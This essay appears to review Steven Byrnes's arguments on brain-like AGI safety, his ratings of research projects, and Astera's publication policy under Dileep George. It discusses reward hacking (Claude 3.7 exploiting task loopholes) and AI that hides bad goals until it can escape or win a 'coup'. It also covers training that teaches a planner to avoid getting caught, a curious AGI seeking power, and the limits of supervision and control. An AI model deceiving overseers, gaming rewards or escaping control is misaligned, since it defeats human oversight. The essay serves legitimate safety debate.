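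Byrnes puts today's LLMs' reliance on imitation at 99%, and illustrates the claim with an invented example in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, when the network's connections are random, its chance of producing the proof is 1 in 10^50. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and training on people's or AI systems' judgments of its answers raises it to 1%. RL with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is right, then raises it to 30%.

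Byrnes compares the stages on a logarithmic scale, counting each doubling of the chance as one bit. Pretraining therefore contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156 bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 | 2% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 | 3% |

In the example, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the 164 bits, a little less than the 99% Byrnes claims. Measured in percentage points, the final stage contributes far more, adding 29 points while pretraining adds only a tenth of a point. The logarithmic scale suits Byrnes's question of where the behaviour came from, because without pretraining the model would never write a correct proof and later training would have nothing to reinforce. Someone who just wants proofs would care more about the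 29 points.

Byrnes also argues that later training changes the network much less than pretraining does. Training on feedback uses far less computing power, and developers often penalise the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state. RL with verifiable rewards uses more computing power than training on feedback, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts rather than updating the network.

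More RL would change these proportions. If pretraining left the chance of a harder proof at one in a trillion and RL raised it to 30%, RL would supply 38 of the 164 bits, or 23%. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may fail as companies expand RL, and says that people should worry more about LLMs scheming if it does.

His reason is that the later stages select for different things. Training on feedback removes much of a model's grumpy or incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that will end when betrayal benefits the model, because the two look the same. RL with verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, which can include lying and cheating. One reader objected that companies were already correcting this, since Claude 3.7 had exploited loopholes in its tasks and Claude 4 did so much less after Anthropic worked on the problem. Byrnes agreed that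 there was room for improvement, but he was worried about a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape, because by the time its developers saw the bad behaviour, it would be too late to train it away.

More RL would therefore make Byrnes's warnings more relevant to LLMs. It would also undermine his case for a separate field, because LLMs and brain-like AGI would start to fail in similar ways.

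### Learning from the systems in between

Another commenter, who claimed only a novice's opinion, saw this convergence as an opportunity. They thought companies would probably keep adding RL to LLMs, then add long-term memory and continual learning if RL didn't produce them. Each addition would make the models more dangerous, but researchers could study systems with most of the dangerous ingredients before anyone combined them all. The commenter still found the last step frightening, since methods that had worked until then might fail, and there might be only one chance to get it right.

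Byrnes had already partly answered this in his post. He argued that if LLMs did become AGI, it would probably be because their makers had removed the things that keep today's models well behaved. The commenter had granted this. They disagree about whether there will be time to learn from intermediate systems. Byrnes expects little time, because he thinks brain-like AGI could arrive suddenly and run on little computing power.

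Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a gentler transition. Byrnes had written that he was baffled that Greenblatt so readily grouped MuZero and LLMs together as machine-learning techniques. Greenblatt replied that the two can differ greatly for alignment purposes, but that many or most of the methods he thinks about would work on both, such as training on human feedback, interpretability, and control (safeguards designed to work even if the AI is hostile). He also expected that a future system like MuZero would probably include an LLM, and that weaker versions would come before a full AGI.

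Byrnes has a strong case against relying on human feedback to train brain-like AGI. In an LLM, light training on feedback selects among habits the model already has. If developers train too hard, the model exploits a flaw in the scoring and prints something harmless like "bean bean bean". A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from reward, so light training would leave it unable to do much. Heavy training would produce a capable planner, and rewarding such a planner for behaviour that looks good can teach it to avoid getting caught.

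Another reader was more optimistic because learned classifiers already work well at tasks such as blocking spam. Byrnes answered that engineers improve spam filters by trial and error, which they can't do with a failure they would see only once.

Byrnes is also sceptical about using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. If an AGI has spent six months working out a strategy for a start-up, a supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand won't know enough to judge that decision without redoing most of the work. But an LLM that kept learning on the job would cause the same problem, so people who supervise LLMs would have to deal with it too. Interpretability and control depend less on how a system learned, since researchers can look inside a network or restrict its access to the internet whether or not it learned by imitation. Byrnes has shown that some popular methods may fail on a brain-like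 AGI, but not that LLM safety research has little to offer.

### Whether to do the work anyway

Byrnes doesn't need to win all of these arguments, since even a modest chance of brain-like AGI could justify having a few people work on its safety. Timing is a bigger problem, because he has conceded that this research would almost certainly be unnecessary if prosaic AGI were about five years away.

Some people now expect it sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics. If Patel is right, and the AI he predicts is a descendant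 of LLMs, Byrnes's concession applies.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The median forecast leaves about 14 years, enough time both for a new kind of AI to appear and for safety researchers to prepare for it.

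Byrnes has since given a reason to doubt his own concession. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argued that if LLMs did become AGI, they would invent the more powerful brain-like kind. He didn't expect them to be any wiser or better at cooperating than people. Somebody would still need a safe reward function for the brain-like AGI, but an AI able to invent it could presumably help to find one, and might make more progress in a month than a few people could in several years. Research done now would matter most if AGI takes longer than Patel expects, or if people can't trust LLMs' help.

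The research also has to produce something useful. A reader of Byrnes's first post welcomed the series as another approach for a growing field to try, but had been "underwhelmed" by earlier progress on brain-based approaches. The reader did not rule out a newcomer making progress. Byrnes himself has serious doubts about both of his main proposals. These doubts are a reasonable argument against moving a large share of the field into this work, but a weaker argument against funding a few researchers, because so few people have tried it.

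## Whether brain-inspired AI research adds to the risk

Funding a few more researchers makes sense only if their work does not bring the danger closer, and Byrnes thinks some brain research would bring it closer. He expects AGI to come from somebody working out how the cortex learns, and he hopes the people now trying will keep failing until there is a much better plan for using the result.

Byrnes thinks the main obstacle to AGI is a missing algorithm rather than a lack of hardware. His best guess is that when someone finds the algorithm, the world will already have enough chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. Working out how the cortex learns would therefore remove the main obstacle to building one, without making it easier to choose a reward function. Nobody can take back an idea after publishing it, either. Byrnes cites US export restrictions on an algorithm,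 which failed to stop it spreading before the courts struck them down.

The claim that knowing the algorithm would do little for safety is the easiest to dispute. Safety researchers can't test a reward function on an algorithm that nobody has invented, so not knowing the algorithm holds back their work too. Byrnes replies that how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding are more or less separate questions. A scientist can study how rats learn knowing only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. That separation works well for identifying rewards but less well for predicting what a mind trained on those rewards would end up wanting, because that also depends on how the mind learns.

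### Getting the order right

Differential technological development means speeding up safer or protective technology relative to dangerous technology, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a society is safer if it learns to make vaccines before it learns to engineer viruses, even if it would end up with the same knowledge either way.

Byrnes wants people to learn how to shape an AGI's motives before they learn the exact rules it could use to build a model of the world. He does not want to prevent AGI forever, and would be happy for research on the cortex to resume once someone had solved the problem of motives.

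In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, the last post of his series, which he revised in January 2026, he rates research projects out of five stars. He gives detailed work on the brain's learning algorithms "negative 5 stars". A project to check his own neuroscience gets three, although he says readers should throw out the whole series if the neuroscience is wrong. It loses one star because he says he is unjustifiably confident of being right, and another because parts of it come uncomfortably close to the research he wants nobody to do. For the same reason, he would rather people put off some of the experiments that could settle his dispute with Jan about the cortex.

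Byrnes gives five stars to the study of human social instincts, which he hopes to imitate in a reward function. He has the impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain's reinforcement learning works, but practically none directly on what its reward function is. He can imagine an experiment that maps the fine wiring of part of the hypothalamus. This fits his policy well, because such a map would probably reveal little about how the cortex learns.

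Reward function design, the search for new kinds of reward for AI systems, gets four stars, or five if it concentrates on alignment. The distinction matters because some rewards make an AI more capable without making it kinder. Byrnes lists curiosity among the field's few interesting ideas so far, and he considers it part of what makes a mind intelligent. A safety researcher who invented a better curiosity reward could therefore end up helping developers build more capable AI.

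### Why Byrnes expects little warning

Publication would be riskier still if a small team could turn an obscure idea into superintelligence before anyone had time to react. Byrnes said in 2025 that he expects this.

Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He guesses that training a human-level AGI from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading LLM in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so the AGI would need about 2 × 10²². One commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, which would put the AGI's training at about $13,000. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could manage it.

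Byrnes also expects the final step to superintelligence to be quick. Without an LLM's store of text to imitate, a brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess. Byrnes argues that a system able to reach human level this way could keep improving with little extra help. He guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. The forecast *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs will lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

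If Byrnes is right, a paper on the cortex could be one of the last public steps before superintelligence, and hardly anyone would recognise it as one. He thinks a leading group could gain a few months, at best, for careful testing by keeping its algorithm secret, but open publication would eliminate that extra time.

Several readers doubted that the core of intelligence is simple. One found it incoherent to cite the brain as evidence for a simple core, since the brain is messier than an LLM. Another suspected that biological machinery outside the genes assembles some of the algorithm as the brain develops. A third disputed Byrnes's estimate that a human-level AGI could run on about one gaming graphics card. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. Nobody knows whether an AGI would need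 a separate number for every synapse, as this calculation assumes.

Byrnes reasons that nobody yet understands the cortex, because a correct simulation could do everything a cortex does and no existing one can. One critic raised a more damaging objection, that even the right algorithm might do nothing interesting without a good training environment and others to imitate. Byrnes's counterexample is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without first learning a grammatical language from adults. But the children had one another to imitate, so the example partly supports the critic.

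Byrnes challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name a bottleneck that would let a new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. Building good enough training environments is a plausible bottleneck, and it would give outsiders time to notice what was happening. Byrnes says his figures are guesses. The case for care over publication depends less on them, because it requires only a fair chance that AI builders are held up by a missing idea.

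### Astera's reasons for building it

Astera also believes that LLMs lack something the brain has, and concludes that researchers should look for it. McCaleb argued in February 2026 that commercial investment concentrates on transformers, the network design behind LLMs, and risks trapping the field in a method that is good but not the best. He added that LLMs have unsolved safety problems of their own, since nobody can reliably explain their decisions or ensure that their goals stay aligned with human values in unfamiliar circumstances. He expects the brain's principles to yield systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Astera had used similar words two months earlier when it announced its neuroscience programme.

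Those words could mean that an AI would divide the world into objects and concepts much as people do, which would make its thoughts easier for people to understand. They could also mean that it would want what people want, but Byrnes argues that this does not follow. He cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that competence can come without concern for others. Even a harmless-sounding motive such as curiosity can go wrong, because a curious AGI might seek power over its situation so that people couldn't stop giving it interesting things to do.

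Astera gave a better argument on its older programme page, which was that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others and that discovering which could steer the whole field. Someone has to study the alternatives to LLMs to learn how they compare. But if Byrnes is right, the result would depend heavily on the reward function, which is not among the problems Astera lists for its AI team. Its neuroscientists come a little closer to that problem, since Astera's *Neuro* includes the question of how the self acquires motivations.

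If Astera found a design that was powerful and very dangerous, it would also have to warn people about it without showing them how to build it, which would be difficult.

### What Astera publishes

In 2025, Astera promised on the programme page to consider the safety implications before releasing source code or publishing results. McCaleb's announcement of George's appointment contains no such promise. McCaleb wrote instead that the work would follow Astera's commitment to open science, and that distributed work serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away".

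However, Astera has not dropped the earlier commitment. It no longer appears on the AI team's page, but in July 2026 Astera's separate *AI Safety* page still had a pledge to "carefully evaluate the implications of releasing code or publishing results". The new version is slightly looser because it leaves out the word "before". Astera does not explain in either version who would decide or what would make a result too dangerous to release.

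Astera (2025) published the current version of its Open Science Policy on 10 December, the day it announced the neuroscience programme. In it, Astera tells researchers to publish their outputs as soon as others can reuse them. Code and data must be public by the time the researchers mention them publicly or give Astera a written report of the findings. Applied literally, this rule would prevent Astera from reading a report before deciding whether to withhold the code. Any safety review would have to happen earlier, unless Astera made an exception.

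The AI team may have more freedom to withhold its work, since Astera says it is under no pressure to publish results. Astera promises more openness from its neuroscientists, saying that everything they do is in the open, that the work is too consequential to keep secret, and that it would be delighted if others built on it. It also wants their discoveries about the brain to guide the design of AI world models. Holding back the AI team's code would therefore not be enough to address Byrnes's worry, because the more important idea might come from a neuroscience dataset.

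Some of the same openness could help him. Astera's neuroscientists are making an atlas of what each brain region represents and how the regions connect. If the atlas covers the hypothalamus and brainstem in enough detail, it could help with the social-instincts research he rates most highly.

### Dileep George and planning ahead

While George was still at Google DeepMind, Byrnes had criticised his plans in a long public reply to a podcast interview. The two agree about much of the science, and both doubt that LLMs will become AGI. George compares the LLM companies to the successful zeppelin makers of the early 1900s, and people like himself to the Wright brothers. Byrnes wrote that George's life goal is to find the cortex's learning algorithm, and that his own is to prepare for what happens if someone like George succeeds.

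George said in the interview that AGI would develop gradually, so people could notice problems and adapt. He also talked about keeping strong AI as a tool rather than a successor.

Byrnes answered that gradual progress gives no warning if nobody is following it. George believed that he was already laying the foundations of AGI, yet only a tiny fraction of AI researchers and neuroscientists followed his papers, and politicians and the public ignored them. Byrnes thought that by the time a new algorithm worked well enough to get their attention, they might have a couple of years left, or no time.

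Byrnes also doubted that a dangerous AGI would reveal itself through a series of small revolts, since people who plan a coup often wait until they expect to win. On keeping AI as a tool, he imagined an owner who stops asking AGIs for advice and tells them to found 100,000 businesses at once. The owner would make so much money that others would have a strong incentive to do the same.

The comparison with a coup assumes an AGI that is already patient and good at deception. Less capable systems might fail clumsily first, and one reader of Byrnes's later work hoped that an AGI would learn badly in public before it learned well. George's approach could make use of these early failures if people treated them as signs of larger ones. Byrnes is not confident that they would. He recalled that in early 2020 pundits mocked the fear of COVID by comparing its death toll so far with that of flu, while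 cases were growing exponentially.

Byrnes could not remember George ever discussing what an AGI would want, so much of his reply addresses positions George might hold. Byrnes did not ask for regulation and, like George, was unenthusiastic about government control of large training runs. He wanted George to work on motives first, and offered to collaborate.

George now leads AI research at Astera, which employs Byrnes as a fellow. Byrnes appears to have published nothing about the appointment, but he has not softened his view of this kind of work, which he rates at minus five stars. In July 2026, five months after George joined, Byrnes updated his argument about sudden arrival and kept a passage in which he calls the search for a more powerful successor to LLMs the most dangerous kind of capabilities research.

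### Criticism from outside, and of Byrnes

Few outsiders seem to have criticised Obelisk or Astera in print for making AI more capable. One likely reason is that AI safety researchers focus mostly on the LLM companies. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a continuous path to superintelligence.

Byrnes has warned that researchers looking for a successor to LLMs often describe their work with safety-sounding words such as "robustness" and "controllability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and fears that campaigners against LLMs will take them for allies. A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, replied that the group objects to growing capabilities regardless of the method. That position would also give it reason to object to Astera.

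The criticism that safety writing helps people build AGI could also apply to Byrnes, though hardly anyone appears to have made it against him publicly. His series explains how the parts of the brain might fit together as one learning system, and argues that engineers could imitate it more easily than most people suppose. An ambitious reader might take that as encouragement to try. But Byrnes generally avoids arguing about whether LLMs will reach AGI, because he regards parts of that discussion as an infohazard, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. This is consistent with his principles, but it makes an important part of his case harder for others to check.

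In Byrnes's defence, the builders did not need him for the broad picture. George co-founded Numenta in 2005 to pursue a theory of the cortex, while Byrnes says in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* that he knew essentially no neuroscience as recently as 2019. Byrnes also does not think that builders are waiting for a safe reward function. He expects companies to run a profitable AGI even if it cares nothing for people, so finding a safe reward function would do little to speed them up. A working account of how the cortex learns would help them far more.
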